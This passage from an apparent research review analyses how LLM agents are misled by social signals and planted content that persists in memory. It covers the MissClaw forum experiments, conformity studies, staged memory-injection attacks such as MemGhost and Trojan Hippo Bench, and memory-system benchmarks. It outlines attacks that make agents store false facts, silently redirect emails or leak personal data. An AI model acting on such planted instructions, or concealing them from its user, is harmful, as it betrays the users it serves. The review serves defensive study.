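The researchers wrote nine cases. In three software cases, the post recommended a version of a real login package with a known security flaw, although a fixed version existed. In three finance cases, it favoured one of two invented cryptocurrency services and left out a weakness of that service. In three reference cases, it praised an invented academic paper with plausible authors and a venue. The user later asked which version to install, which service to use or which papers to cite. A separate run of Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers, counting an answer as misled if it recommended the flawed option without mentioning the risk or cited the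 invented paper.

The finance cases need a different interpretation from the rest because the services in them do not exist. An agent can look up security advisories and conference proceedings, but the thread was the only information available about these services. A careful person in the same position might have followed it too.

### Agreement and status

In the first experiment, the user asked the question right after the heartbeat, in the same session, while the thread was still in context, so long-term memory was not involved. Zhang and colleagues varied whether the thread's author was a moderator or an ordinary member, and whether the comments all endorsed the claim or included at least one that expressed doubt.

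The agents followed the false claim most often when a moderator had posted it and every commenter agreed. Much of the effect remained when an ordinary user posted the claim and every commenter agreed, but it fell sharply when a moderator posted it and one comment expressed doubt. The invented papers depended most on agreement, while the agents often followed the software and finance claims whenever both signals were present. The researchers conclude that agreement matters more than status, and note that it is also easier to fake, since anyone can open several accounts but few people can become a moderator.

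That conclusion is probably right, but the design does not quite isolate the effect of agreement. In the threads without agreement, someone voiced doubt, so the agent received a warning as well as a split opinion. A thread with no comments would have shown whether the difference came from the praise or the doubt. If it came mostly from the doubt, one honest sceptic could protect every agent that reads the thread, and an attacker with five accounts could not easily remove that person's comment.

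*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared the effects of agreement and status in many more trials, but without any memory. Four small open models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, saw answers from six simulated colleagues, and then answered again. When three colleagues gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, the models abandoned a correct answer 15.6% of the time. When all six gave the same wrong answer, they did so 62.9% of the time. Giving one colleague in the split group a title such as "team leader" raised the rate only from 15.6% to 20.6%. The colleagues gave no reasons, so the models saw only the answers and who gave them.

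Results varied widely between models. Under unanimous pressure, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its correct answers, while Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18.4%. Qu and colleagues also found that unanimous peers swayed models much more toward wrong answers than toward right ones. When six peers all gave the right answer, the share of wrong answers that models corrected rose from 32.7% to 51.5%. Some of that gap may be due to difficulty, since the questions a model first gets wrong are likely to be harder.

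Agents seem to be influenced more by seeing others agree than by being told that they do. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) placed agents with a private dissenting opinion in group conversations, using eight models. Some agents were also told that the others appeared supportive. Removing that statement lowered conformity by only 3.2 percentage points on average. On a forum, a run of approving comments might therefore influence an agent more than a vote count, though Zhang and colleagues did not vary the votes.

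Adding more agents does not always make a group more persuasive. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) asked models questions alone and again after other agents had argued for a plausible wrong answer. When the other agents had no particular roles, their influence grew with the size of the group and levelled off at about seven agents. When they played scripted parts, such as an expert who endorses the claim and a doubter who comes to accept it, their influence peaked at six. With nine or more scripted agents, the model made fewer errors than it had alone. The researchers suggest that a group so large and well coordinated looked suspicious. The published MissClaw threads had five voices, a post and four comments, which is fewer than the six or seven at which influence stopped growing.

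Status may matter more than the moderator test suggests. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) kept the earlier answers unanimous, varied whether they came from friends, experts or other language models, and found that human experts carried more weight than other models. A moderator's badge shows that someone runs a community, but it is weak evidence that they know anything about login software. A post by a named security researcher, or a message from the user's manager, might have more influence even if nothing else agreed with it. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) found that the factors behind conformity varied greatly from model to model, and warned that even an irrelevant trait such as shirt colour could become a sign of status in the right context.

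### Persona and web search

The table shows how often each persona gave a misled answer when a moderator had posted the claim and every commenter agreed. The published percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 36, which implies that each agent faced each of the nine cases four times.

| Persona | Misled answers without web search | Misled answers with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 22 of 36 (61.1%) | 22 of 36 (61.1%) |
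| Cheerful | 21 of 36 (58.3%) | 19 of 36 (52.8%) |
| Curious | 18 of 36 (50.0%) | 18 of 36 (50.0%) |
| Wise | 18 of 36 (50.0%) | 17 of 36 (47.2%) |
| Sceptical | 6 of 36 (16.7%) | 4 of 36 (11.1%) |

With 36 runs, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well) is about 45% to 75% for the bold agent and about 8% to 32% for the sceptical one, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between them. The differences among the other four personas are small enough to be due to chance.

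The wording of the sceptical persona helps explain its success. Its file instructed the agent to ask for sources and gave the sample response "Just because everyone believes it doesn't make it true," which is close to a direct warning about the test. A user who only asked for a cautious assistant might get less protection.

Zhang and colleagues also had no cases in which the thread was right, so they did not test whether the sceptical agent would reject good advice as readily as bad. Xu and colleagues found that this can happen when they trained a small Llama model only on examples of resisting false claims from a group. When the other agents were telling the truth, the trained model gave wrong answers to 38.5% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. Adding examples of accepting sound advice to the training reduced that to 1.1% and kept most of the resistance to false claims. Without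 extra training, GPT-4o abandoned 46.0% of its correct answers under group pressure, but only 17.8% when its prompt told it to settle on its own answer first and to demand proof before changing it.

Web search made little difference while the thread was still in context. Across all five personas, misled answers fell from 85 to 80 of 180. The agent chose whether to search, and it could still side with the thread after searching. Misled answers fell from 23 to 16 of 60 in the reference cases and rose from 29 to 33 in the finance cases. Both changes are small enough to be chance, but a search would have found little useful information in the finance cases because neither service existed.

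### From the session to long-term memory

To test whether the claims could outlast the session, Zhang and colleagues kept the most persuasive version of each thread. After the heartbeat, the agent did unrelated tasks, then the user asked it to save notes. The requests ranged from a casual "oh and jot down anything interesting from today" to an instruction to review the whole session and save useful findings to the long-term memory file, identified by name. None of the requests mentioned the forum. The researchers then started a fresh session and asked the question about software, finance or references.

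In a further experiment, the heartbeat no longer directed the agent to the false post. The agent browsed a community of 20 posts, 19 of them harmless, and more harmless posts appeared over time. OpenClaw also trimmed old tool results as usual.

The table gives the results of both experiments as counts. The percentages imply 45 runs for each kind of request, which fits one run for each combination of nine cases and five personas.

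| User's request to save notes | Shown the post directly: claim stored | Misled later, no search | Misled later, with search | Post among 20: claim stored | Misled later, no search | Misled later, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Casual hint | 12 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Polite request | 18 | 11 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Direct instruction | 29 | 19 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
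| Instruction naming the memory file | 41 | 34 | 19 | 13 | 8 | 5 |

When the researchers showed the agents the post directly, the write rate rose from zero with no request to 91.1% with the strongest request. The later-action rate, as a share of all runs, reached 75.6% without web search and 42.2% with it. The user in these runs wanted a record of the day's work, and the agent, which had read the thread in the same session, saved the claim along with everything else.

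The row of zeros serves as a control because it shows how the agents answered in a fresh session with no stored note. None of them recommended a flawed version, chose a weak service or cited an invented paper, so the misled answers in the other rows almost certainly came from the notes. The zeros also suggest that this version of OpenClaw seldom saved such claims unprompted, at least in sessions of this length. In longer sessions, OpenClaw's automatic save before compaction might store a claim without the user asking.

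With the strongest request, 34 of 41 stored claims (83%) went on to mislead, compared with 38 of 59 (64%) for the three weaker requests combined. The difference may be due to where the agent wrote the note. The strongest request named the long-term file, which the model receives in every session. An agent given a vaguer request might use a daily note and never search for it.

A stored note also seems to have been more persuasive than the thread itself. In the same-session experiment, which used the same personas and social signals, agents without search gave misled answers in 47.2% of runs. After the strongest save request and a reset, the figure was 75.6%, even though the agent first had to save the claim. Zhang and colleagues do not make this comparison, and the two procedures differ in other ways, so it is only suggestive. Still, it fits their view that an agent treats what it finds in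 memory as its own knowledge. The strongest request also asked for "useful findings", so any claim saved in response had already been treated as useful.

The sceptical persona gave less protection at this stage than its earlier results suggest. If each persona accounted for nine of the 45 runs, the other four could have produced at most 36 of the 41 stored claims, so the sceptical agent must have saved the false claim in at least five of its runs. It may still have ignored those notes later.

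Web search helped more in a fresh session than in the original one, cutting misled answers from 34 to 19 of 45 after the strongest request. The biggest drop came in the finance cases, from 11 to 3 of 15, even though there was nothing for search to find. One possible explanation is that an agent with only a short note to rely on treats the lack of any trace of the service as a warning sign, while an agent with a whole approving thread in its context does not.

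Whether a false claim survives storage also depends on the model. In another test, Xu and colleagues had the subject agent summarise the group's discussion, then asked it the question again with only the summary as background, so the write and retrieval rates were both 100% by design. GPT-5 abandoned 27.4% of its correct answers right after the discussion but only 3.0% when it worked from its summary. The rate barely changed for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 53.3% to 49.4%, and rose for Llama 3.1-8B, from 61.7% to 85.1%. An experiment on one model cannot show which of these patterns is typical.

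### One false post among twenty

With 19 harmless posts around the false one, the highest rate at which agents stored the false claim fell from 91.1% to 28.9%. The highest rate at which they later acted on it fell from 75.6% to 17.8% in runs without search, and from 42.2% to 11.1% in runs with search. Finance claims got through most often. After the strongest request, agents stored them in 9 of 15 runs and acted on them in 5.

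Browsing the feed protected agents mainly because they stored the claim less often. Across the four kinds of request, agents stored it in 100 of 180 runs when they saw the post directly and in 31 of 180 when they browsed the feed. Stored claims then misled the agent in 72 of the 100 direct cases (72%) and 18 of the 31 feed cases (58%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that stored claims affected behaviour less reliably in the feed experiment, but with only 31 stored claims, that difference could easily be due to chance.

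The experiment doesn't show what caused the fall because it changed several things at once. The agent no longer went straight to the false post, it had 19 others to read, and the software may have trimmed the post from the context before the user asked for notes. Each of these could reduce writing. A cleaner design would have added harmless posts in stages. It might also have shown whether one false post in a hundred still gets through, which is closer to what an agent would meet on a busy site.

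A later test suggests the effect is weak under similar conditions. Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MEMORY Wins All*, ran a May 2026 version of OpenClaw on a different model. When the attacker relied only on comments planted in a busy feed, the agent gave answers on the attacker's side in 3% to 22% of cases. In three of four subject areas, that rate was lower than for an agent with a clean memory.

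### What such small numbers allow

Each row has 45 runs, so one run changes a rate by 2.2 percentage points. After direct exposure, the later-action rate was 75.6% without search (95% confidence interval roughly 61% to 86%) and 42.2% with search (roughly 29% to 57%). These intervals do not overlap, so the benefit of search looks real. In the feed experiment, the corresponding intervals are about 9% to 31% and 5% to 23%, and the apparent benefit of search is a difference of three runs. The rows with no stored claims do not rule out a low write rate, because a true rate of 5% would produce no stored claims in 45 runs about one time in ten.

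Each result for a single subject area comes from 15 runs. After a direct instruction to save, agents that saw the post directly stored 13 of 15 finance claims and 5 of 15 software claims, a gap large enough to take seriously. In the feed experiment, however, agents stored 5 of 15 finance claims after a polite request and 2 of 15 after a firmer one. This difference is probably noise, since nothing in the design explains why a firmer request would make an agent write less.

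These calculations also make the results look slightly more certain than they are, because they treat every run as independent. The runs used only nine threads, so one unusually convincing thread would have raised the results for all five personas. More runs of the same threads would narrow the intervals but would not show how agents respond to other threads.

The experiments can therefore show that content from ordinary posts in a feed can reach a later answer, and that agreement, persona and the user's request all greatly affect how often this happens. They can't predict how often it will happen in daily use.

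### Newer models and later versions

Claude Haiku 4.5 was already a small model when the group tested it, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the heartbeat experiment on a stronger one. The closest evidence comes from *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. In a simulated network of six agents, one was told to promote an invented claim, and the other five were free to judge it for themselves. Each agent kept a private memory, exchanged messages with its neighbours, and searched a small artificial web to which all six could add articles.

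When the researchers simply asked the models about the claims, acceptance ranged from 0% to 9.1%. After ten rounds of interaction, acceptance among the five free agents ranged from 33.7% to 96.0%, depending on the model and on who could message whom. Across three network layouts, acceptance averaged 35.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, 39.9% for Claude Opus 5, 50.4% for GPT-5.5 and 88.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Larger models were not reliably safer, and among the Qwen3 models, acceptance rose from 85.0% at 8 billion parameters to 94.5% at 32 billion.

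The content of a claim made some difference. On average across four Qwen models, agents accepted 97.8% of highly plausible claims and still accepted 82.4% of impossible ones. They accepted claims about commerce more often than claims about mathematics, perhaps because new products appear all the time, while a new theorem has to fit with existing ones. Similarly, on MissClaw, invented financial services got through the crowded feed more often than invented software versions or academic papers.

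Agreement in the network can also grow from one source. An agent that accepted the claim wrote an article supporting it, which other agents could then find in their searches. With five free agents, increasing the number of dishonest agents from one to five raised acceptance only from 84.4% to 88.5%, because the agents convinced by a single dishonest agent went on to convince others. A rule requiring a second source would fail here, since the second source would often be another agent repeating the first.

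The claims also persisted without the dishonest agent. When Yu and colleagues removed it after five rounds in tests of two small models, acceptance changed by less than one percentage point over the next five rounds. Corrections were only partly effective. Without them, 84.4% of the free agents accepted the claims. Articles refuting the claims lowered this to 57.1%, and a correction sent to every agent lowered it to 27.8%. A general reminder to think independently, given from the start, lowered it only to 79.7%.

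This experiment differs from the one on MissClaw in ways that probably raise the acceptance rates. The agents discussed one claim for ten rounds, whereas a browsing agent might see it only once. Every claim concerned something invented, and nothing on the artificial web contradicted it. The researchers also measured whether agents said they accepted the claim, but did not give them a later task in a fresh session. The results are good evidence that stronger models remain open to social influence, but they do not show how often such a model would save a false post and act on it a week later.

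OpenClaw has also changed. A fix proposed in February 2026 removes heartbeat turns from the session's transcript when there was nothing to report. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, *Heartbeat*, background runs still use the main session unless the user turns on the option to give each run a fresh one. The chat history still hides quiet runs. The bigger change is that the default heartbeat prompt is now narrow, and users who want regular checks of an inbox or a calendar have to set them up. A new installation is therefore less likely to read a stranger's post unprompted, but a user who sets up such checks may restore much of the old behavior.

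Two other limits could have made the figures too high or too low. The judge was the same model as the agents and might share their blind spots, although the researchers checked a sample of its decisions by hand. The false posts also never changed, whereas a determined attacker could revise them after seeing how agents respond. On a live site, a moderator might delete the post or another member might object to it, and the first experiment suggests that one objection can have a large effect.

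### Parallels with human memory

Zhang and colleagues compare their results with findings about people, and the closest parallel is conformity. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people often went along with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. Later work showed that conformity depends on who is in the group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites a 1990 study in which conformity to a wrong answer was 32% when group identity played no part, 58% when the answer came from the person's own group and 8% when it came from an opposing one.

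Agents behave similarly, but the cause may differ. Psychologists distinguish going along with a group to fit in from using its opinion as evidence. Asch's participants could see the lines for themselves, so they did not need the group's opinion as evidence. An agent choosing between two invented financial services cannot see the facts for itself, so treating five opinions as evidence is reasonable, but the agent mistakenly counts them as independent.

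The group also points to source confusion, in which people remember a claim but misremember where they heard it. An agent's note that has lost its source has much the same effect. Unlike a human memory, though, the note is a text file that someone can open and read, and the software could have recorded the source when the agent wrote it.

The sleeper effect fits these results less closely. It describes a message from an untrustworthy source that keeps its influence after people have forgotten why they distrusted it. On MissClaw, the stored claims came from threads that looked trustworthy, with a moderator's post and unanimous approval. The experiments did not include a discredited source or compare short delays with long ones. An agent's note also keeps the same wording unless someone edits or deletes the file, while a person's memory fades.

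## Staged attacks that follow planted text to a later action

The false posts on MissClaw read like ordinary advice, and the agents saved them only when a user asked for notes. In a staged attack, researchers write content designed to make an assistant save it, put it where the assistant will read it, and check what the assistant does in a later session. Because they control every step, they can measure how often the content reaches the next one.

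### From the memory store to the inbox

In one of the first studies, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou and colleagues corrupted the document collection that a language model searches before answering. In another, *AgentPoison* (2024), Chen and colleagues did the same to an agent's memory or knowledge base. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that both attacks assume direct access to the stored data, which most outsiders don't have.

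Dong and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025). Their attacker only talks to the agent, and the agent saves the bad record itself. This attack suits an agent that serves many people. Torres, Shrestha and Misra object in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) that an attacker targeting a personal assistant would need the user's login.

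In most of the 2026 studies, the attacker stays outside the system and the agent fetches the hostile content during its normal work. *Zombie Agents* (2026) used web pages, but according to Torres and colleagues, the agent had to store the same content hundreds of times. Later studies reduced this to a single document or email, and the attacker could not watch the agent's reaction and try again.

### An invented fact about the user

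Pulipaka and colleagues hid a passage in documents that someone might share with an assistant, such as court filings, patents, code and news articles. The passage was meant to make the assistant save an invented fact about the user. In one example, a marketing page makes the assistant remember that the user prefers a certain brand of drink. In a more serious one, the assistant remembers that the user wants all exported files uploaded to an outside address.

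The group made 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs, the memory was meant to change what the assistant says, for instance about products, politics or the user's personal circumstances, and in the other 200, how an agent uses its tools. The hidden passage had the same wording in every pair, apart from the memory itself. A write counted only if another language model judged that the stored note kept the attacker's meaning.

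When the assistant itself decided what to save, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the 500 conversational memories and 91.5% of the 200 memories about actions. Kimi K2.6 stored 95.0% and 81.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and only 6.5%. Claude often told the user that it was refusing and why.

These rates depend heavily on the attacker's effort. The group had refined the attack's wording with an automated search on other models. An earlier, simpler attack got 4.2% of the conversational memories into GPT-5.5 and none into Sonnet 4.6, though it got 79.0% into DeepSeek V4-Pro. The 99.8% write rate therefore applies to a prepared attack and would be a poor estimate of how often an arbitrary misleading web page gets into memory.

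The software around the model also affects how much it stores. GPT-5.5 stored less when the researchers gave it instructions and a memory tool modelled on those of Claude or Gemini. Its write rate for conversational memories also fell to 75.0% when a separate program decided what to save. That program saw only the user's question and the assistant's answer, so the false fact had to appear in the answer to be saved. The average write rate ranged from 24.3% to 63.8% depending on which small model ran the program.

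### Why 60–89% is not an overall success rate

In their study's best-known result, Pulipaka and colleagues found that planted memories led to the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of successful retrievals. The researchers put the false memory into the agent's memory file themselves, then gave the agent a new task in a simulated workplace and checked whether it performed or attempted the harmful action. Because they had already handled both writing and retrieval, the attack could not fail at either step.

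The range also applies only to tasks related to the planted memory, such as exporting a file when the memory is about exported files. On unrelated tasks, the agents acted on the memory in 6–17% of runs. Across all 1,200 runs, half of them on related tasks, the rate was 45.5%.

The range is easy to misread, partly because Pulipaka and colleagues describe it inconsistently. Their abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives it as a share of successful injections, which would include stored memories that are never retrieved. The paper's introduction calls it a retrieval rate. The paper's definitions and results support only the description in terms of successful retrievals.

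The overall rates, from storage to action, were lower. With GPT-5.4 and a related later task, the agent stored the planted memory in 81 of 100 attempts, retrieved it in 73 and acted on it in 63. The table compares these overall rates with the partial ones. A separate model picked out the relevant memories.

| Model | Memories about actions stored | Acted on when already in context, related task | All steps completed, related task | All steps completed, unrelated task |
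|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 83% | 63% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 79% | 65% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 60% | 3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 89% | 60% | 5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 82% | 66% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 80% | Not reported | Not reported |

The columns do not multiply exactly because the overall rates start from slightly different write rates (81% instead of 97% for GPT-5.4). When the memory is already in place, Sonnet 4.6 looks only somewhat safer than GPT-5.5. Over the whole sequence, however, the attack succeeded in 3% of attempts on Sonnet 4.6 and 65% on GPT-5.5, because Sonnet 4.6 stored so little.

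Sonnet seems to be more cautious about documents than about its own memory. Other models show a similar split. Memories that told the agent to leak data were among the hardest to get stored, but once they were stored, agents acted on them more often than on any other kind, in 44.4% to 66.7% of runs depending on the model. The models may have learned to resist instructions in outside documents but not in their own memory.

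Most models that did not act on a planted memory ignored it without comment. That protects the user for the moment but leaves the memory in place for a later task that may fit it better. How often the memory is retrieved again depends on the retrieval method. When a model chose which memories were relevant, it returned the planted ones on 13–18% of unrelated agent tasks. A similarity search that always returned the five closest of 40 to 60 memories included the planted ones at least 98% of the time. The researchers attribute this to how closely the planted memories resembled ordinary work requests.

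In conversations, the assistants tended to treat an invented health condition or money problem as a real constraint and adjust their advice to fit. The user might not find this odd, since it looks like personalisation.

The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three live products. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did so in 22. The results confirm that the laboratory set-up resembled the real products, but they don't measure any product's normal failure rate, because the researchers had picked attacks that had already worked in the laboratory.

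### Where the sequence breaks

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the stages in order in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, whereas Pulipaka and colleagues measured them separately. In the first session, an agent modelled on OpenClaw received a hostile request and could save something from it. The researchers ended the session, deleted the conversation, kept whatever the agent had stored, and opened a new session with an innocent request.

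They ran 486 cases three times each on five models, in simulated shopping, travel and finance services. Their attacker may be an ordinary user of the agent, which is closer to Dong and colleagues' assumption than to a hidden passage in a document. They also looked beyond memory to planted content that could survive in the agent's working files or in records kept by a connected application.

On average, the agents stored the content in 77.4% of attempts. It came back in 86.3% of the cases where they had stored it, and it changed the agent's behaviour in 64.6% of the cases where it came back. Overall, 41.9% of attempts changed the agent's behaviour.

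Similar overall rates can have different causes. In the shopping tests, GLM-5.1 stored the planted content in 37.0% of attempts but acted on it every time it came back. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, stored it in 96.3% of attempts and acted on 39.6% of what came back. Their overall rates were 34.6% and 28.4%, respectively. A developer using GLM would benefit most from working on what happens after storage, while one using Llama would gain far more from checking what is written to memory.

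Model refusals accounted for 71.3% of the failures to store planted content. When stored content was not retrieved, the agent usually had not searched its memory at all (79.4% of those failures). An agent that rarely searches its memory is less exposed to planted content, but it is also a less useful assistant. Content in automatically loaded files reached the agent every time, compared with about half the time for content it had to search for.

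Success depended most on the attacker's aim. Attempts to plant false facts succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for attempts to change the agent's actions and 6.8% for attempts to change its preferences. Xie and colleagues suggest that an agent readily accepts a fact as background, whereas a planted preference has to override the criteria the agent already uses to make choices.

The low figure for preferences contrasts with the results of Pulipaka and colleagues, who found that planted product and brand preferences influenced 41.5% of models' answers on average, even with unrelated questions included. Much of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Xie's group tested whether a preference could tip a choice that was already subject to constraints, while Pulipaka's group counted any detectable influence, however weak. Across all the kinds of conversational memory Pulipaka's group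 tested, planted content materially shaped 16.0% to 38.0% of answers, depending on the model.

### When the software saves everything

Torres and colleagues report a write rate of about 98%, but most of their agents had little choice about whether to save. The group built an office assistant that runs when an email or calendar invitation arrives, processes it, and saves a record. The hostile text reached the model through the output of a mail or calendar tool, and the user did not have to open or share anything. In their main example, an email says a colleague's address has changed. When the user later asks the assistant to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

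They tested five existing memory systems with four models, most of them small or inexpensive. Each system first built up memories from a simulated working week. The researchers then ran 16 scenarios five times each, sending one hostile message followed by one innocent request. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite material before saving it, ever lost the planted content at the writing step. The 98% figure therefore mainly reflects software that keeps nearly everything it receives, and is weak evidence of how convincing the emails were.

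Planted memories changed the agent's behaviour in about 60% of cases on average. The researchers describe this rate as measured after retrieval, so it probably counts only cases in which the agent retrieved a planted memory, and the overall rate would be somewhat lower. ExpeL was the least affected system, with rates from 28% to 63%. It stores past attempts at tasks as examples, which the researchers think an agent is less likely to treat as established fact.

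A low attack success rate can also come from a weak agent, because an agent that fails to send an email can't send it to the wrong person. With Llama 3.1 8B, the MemoryOS system acted on the planted content in only 42% of cases, partly because it struggled to carry out the user's request and instead asked for more information or called the wrong tool.

The group also tried a standard prompt injection from AgentDojo, a widely used security test. The agents stored it about as often as the other emails, but it changed their later behaviour in at most 16.7% of cases, because they seldom retrieved it and it had not been written to target a later request. Based on these results, the group proposed checking what an agent saves and retrieves.

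### An email the agent does not mention

Most of these studies score attacks without considering that a user might notice a strange new memory and delete it. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by counting its attack, MemGhost, as successful only if the agent stored a false memory, gave no hint of it in its reply, and acted on it in a later session.

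The group used a real mail server and put one hostile email among ordinary ones in an inbox. In some runs, the user asked the agent to go through the inbox. In others, the agent went through it during a heartbeat, when the software might show the user nothing. The attacker could send only one email, got no feedback, and did not know which model would read it or when. The table gives results for 56 test cases per model.

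| Model | Stored, user asked | All conditions met, user asked | Stored, heartbeat | All conditions met, heartbeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 75.0% | 96.4% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.8% | 48.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 71.4% | 92.9% | 80.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 98.2% | 21.4% | 94.6% | 78.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 89.3% | 76.8% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.4% | 42.9% | 96.4% | 75.0% |

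Every model did worse in heartbeats. For some models, the difference was almost entirely in what the user could see. MiniMax stored the false memory in nearly every run, but when the user was present, it tended to include its private reasoning in the reply, which revealed the attack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that as developers train agents to work quietly and report briefly, they may also make attacks of this kind harder to notice.

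In a further test, the user asked the agent to report what it had checked and done. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, the overall rate fell from 75.0% to 1.8%, but the agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of runs, and the memory affected later behaviour in 48.2%. The attack failed by the group's definition because the user could now find out, but the user might not read the report carefully or remove the memory.

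The way the cases were selected pushes the rates up. The group began with 200 cases, inserted each false memory directly into OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 in which it changed the agent's behaviour. This makes sense for studying delivery, but it removes many of the failures that would otherwise occur at the last step. If the dropped cases had all been kept and had failed, the 87.5% rate for GPT-5.4 would be about 47%.

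Second, a language model trained for the purpose wrote the emails. Five simpler, hand-written attacks failed every time against GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, but the plainest of them succeeded in 78.6% of heartbeat runs on Grok 4.1 Fast, so an attacker doesn't always need a specially trained model.

*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex with four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and reported that outside content rarely made an agent overwrite its own memory files. The failure of simple attacks on stronger models helps explain the apparent conflict with MemGhost. The attempts in *Bad Memory* were exploratory and targeted files of standing instructions, which the researchers suspect agents treat as more privileged than ordinary text. MemGhost used a trained attacker and counted a false memory wherever the agent stored it.

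Gadgil and colleagues therefore placed the hostile text in the files themselves and found that it could change the agent's behaviour in that session and later ones. This could also happen in practice, because developers often copy one another's instruction files from public sites, and someone who pastes in a whole file adopts every line of it. Nobody then has to trick the agent into saving the hostile text, because the user saves it.

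### What the researchers decide in advance

In all four studies that follow content from a first message to a later action, the attack needs only one exposure, but the studies differ in almost every other way.

| Study | What the attacker can do | Models | Where content persists | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Alter a document the user shares | Six, including GPT-5.5 | Memories saved by the assistant or a separate program | Stored, retrieved and acted on | 3–66% for actions on related tasks |
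| Xie and colleagues | Send the agent a request | Five, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Memory, files and application records | Stored, returned and acted on | 41.9% on average |
| Torres and colleagues | Send an email or invitation | Four, including GPT-5.4-mini | Five existing memory systems | Planted memory changes behaviour | About 60%, probably of retrievals |
| Zhang and colleagues (MemGhost) | Send an email | Six, including GPT-5.4 | Mainly the agent's own files | Stored, not revealed and acted on | 21.4–91.1% |

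The rates in the last column are not directly comparable across studies. MemGhost has the strictest definition of success and also the highest rates, which reflect its trained attacker and filtered cases at least as much as the weakness of the agents. Sonnet 4.6 completed the sequence in 3% of attempts in one study and 71.4% in another, and the studies differed in the attack, the software and the kind of memory planted.

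Together, the studies show that an outsider can get text into an agent's memory with one message and influence what the agent does in a later session. The attacks worked on several widely used models and many kinds of memory, so the weakness is unlikely to be specific to one product. None of the studies tested the models that the leading laboratories released later in 2026, and the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and its competitors shows how much results can depend on the model.

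These staged attacks do not measure how often this happens to real users, because the researchers fix in advance most of the conditions that would determine the frequency. The agent always reads the hostile content. The next request is usually one that the content was written for, and it comes soon afterwards, before the user has had weeks to correct the agent or tidy its memory. Pulipaka and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically test deletion, correction or review by the user.

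The later request alone can change the attack's success rate more than twentyfold. With Kimi K2.6, a planted memory about an action completed the sequence in 66% of attempts when the later task was related and 3% when it was not. If one later task in twenty were related, the average would be about 6% per task. But for a user who eventually makes the related request, the risk at that moment would be closer to 66%, because the memory remains stored until then. Both figures apply only if the user's agent has read the document, and none of these experiments can show how likely that is.

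An attacker can also choose trigger subjects that almost every user will eventually mention. In *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a planted email stays inactive in memory until the user discusses money, health, tax, identity or a legal matter. It is then meant to make the agent send the user's personal information to the attacker.

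## Benchmarks that compare memory designs

The staged attacks mostly tested different models or different hostile messages. A benchmark can instead hold the attack constant and change the memory system. If two systems receive the same email and the agent then does the same tasks, any difference in the outcome comes from what each system stores, how it rewrites stored content, and what it returns to the model. These differences matter to developers because they can replace or reconfigure a memory system much more easily than they can change a model.

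### One planted observation, then ordinary work

Yang and colleagues built MemoryDojo to compare memory designs. It contains 155 sequences of 3 to 60 sessions, in which an agent does routine office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, such as deleting the largest file in a drive or comparing electric-car rentals. In 93 sequences, all the tasks come from one of these areas, and in 31 they come from all four. The other 31 repeat the mixed sequences after a long history of unrelated conversations.

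Each session starts with a fresh context window. The software retrieves memories that match the user's request and places them before the request. The agent does the task, and the memory system then receives a record of the session. In one session, usually the first, the researchers add planted text to the result of one tool call. The text is meant to make the agent send a certain email or Slack message, transfer $10 to a certain account, or recommend a certain hotel. The researchers plant nothing else, so the text can affect later sessions only through memory.

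The table shows the results for the 93 single-area sequences with GPT-5.6-Luna as the model.

| Memory system | What it stores | Later tasks with planted content retrieved | Acted on when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Notes on whole sessions, with links between them | 89.84% | 23.39% | 21.02% | 45.70% |
| Memora | Short facts linked to the original episodes | 86.18% | 23.65% | 20.38% | 38.71% |
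| Letta | A core block that loads every time, plus searchable archives | 64.88% | 23.59% | 15.30% | 16.67% |
| Mem0 | Facts that a model extracts from each session | 56.70% | 13.93% | 7.90% | 14.52% |
| Graphiti | Episodes and a network of linked facts | 33.43% | 23.21% | 7.76% | 24.73% |

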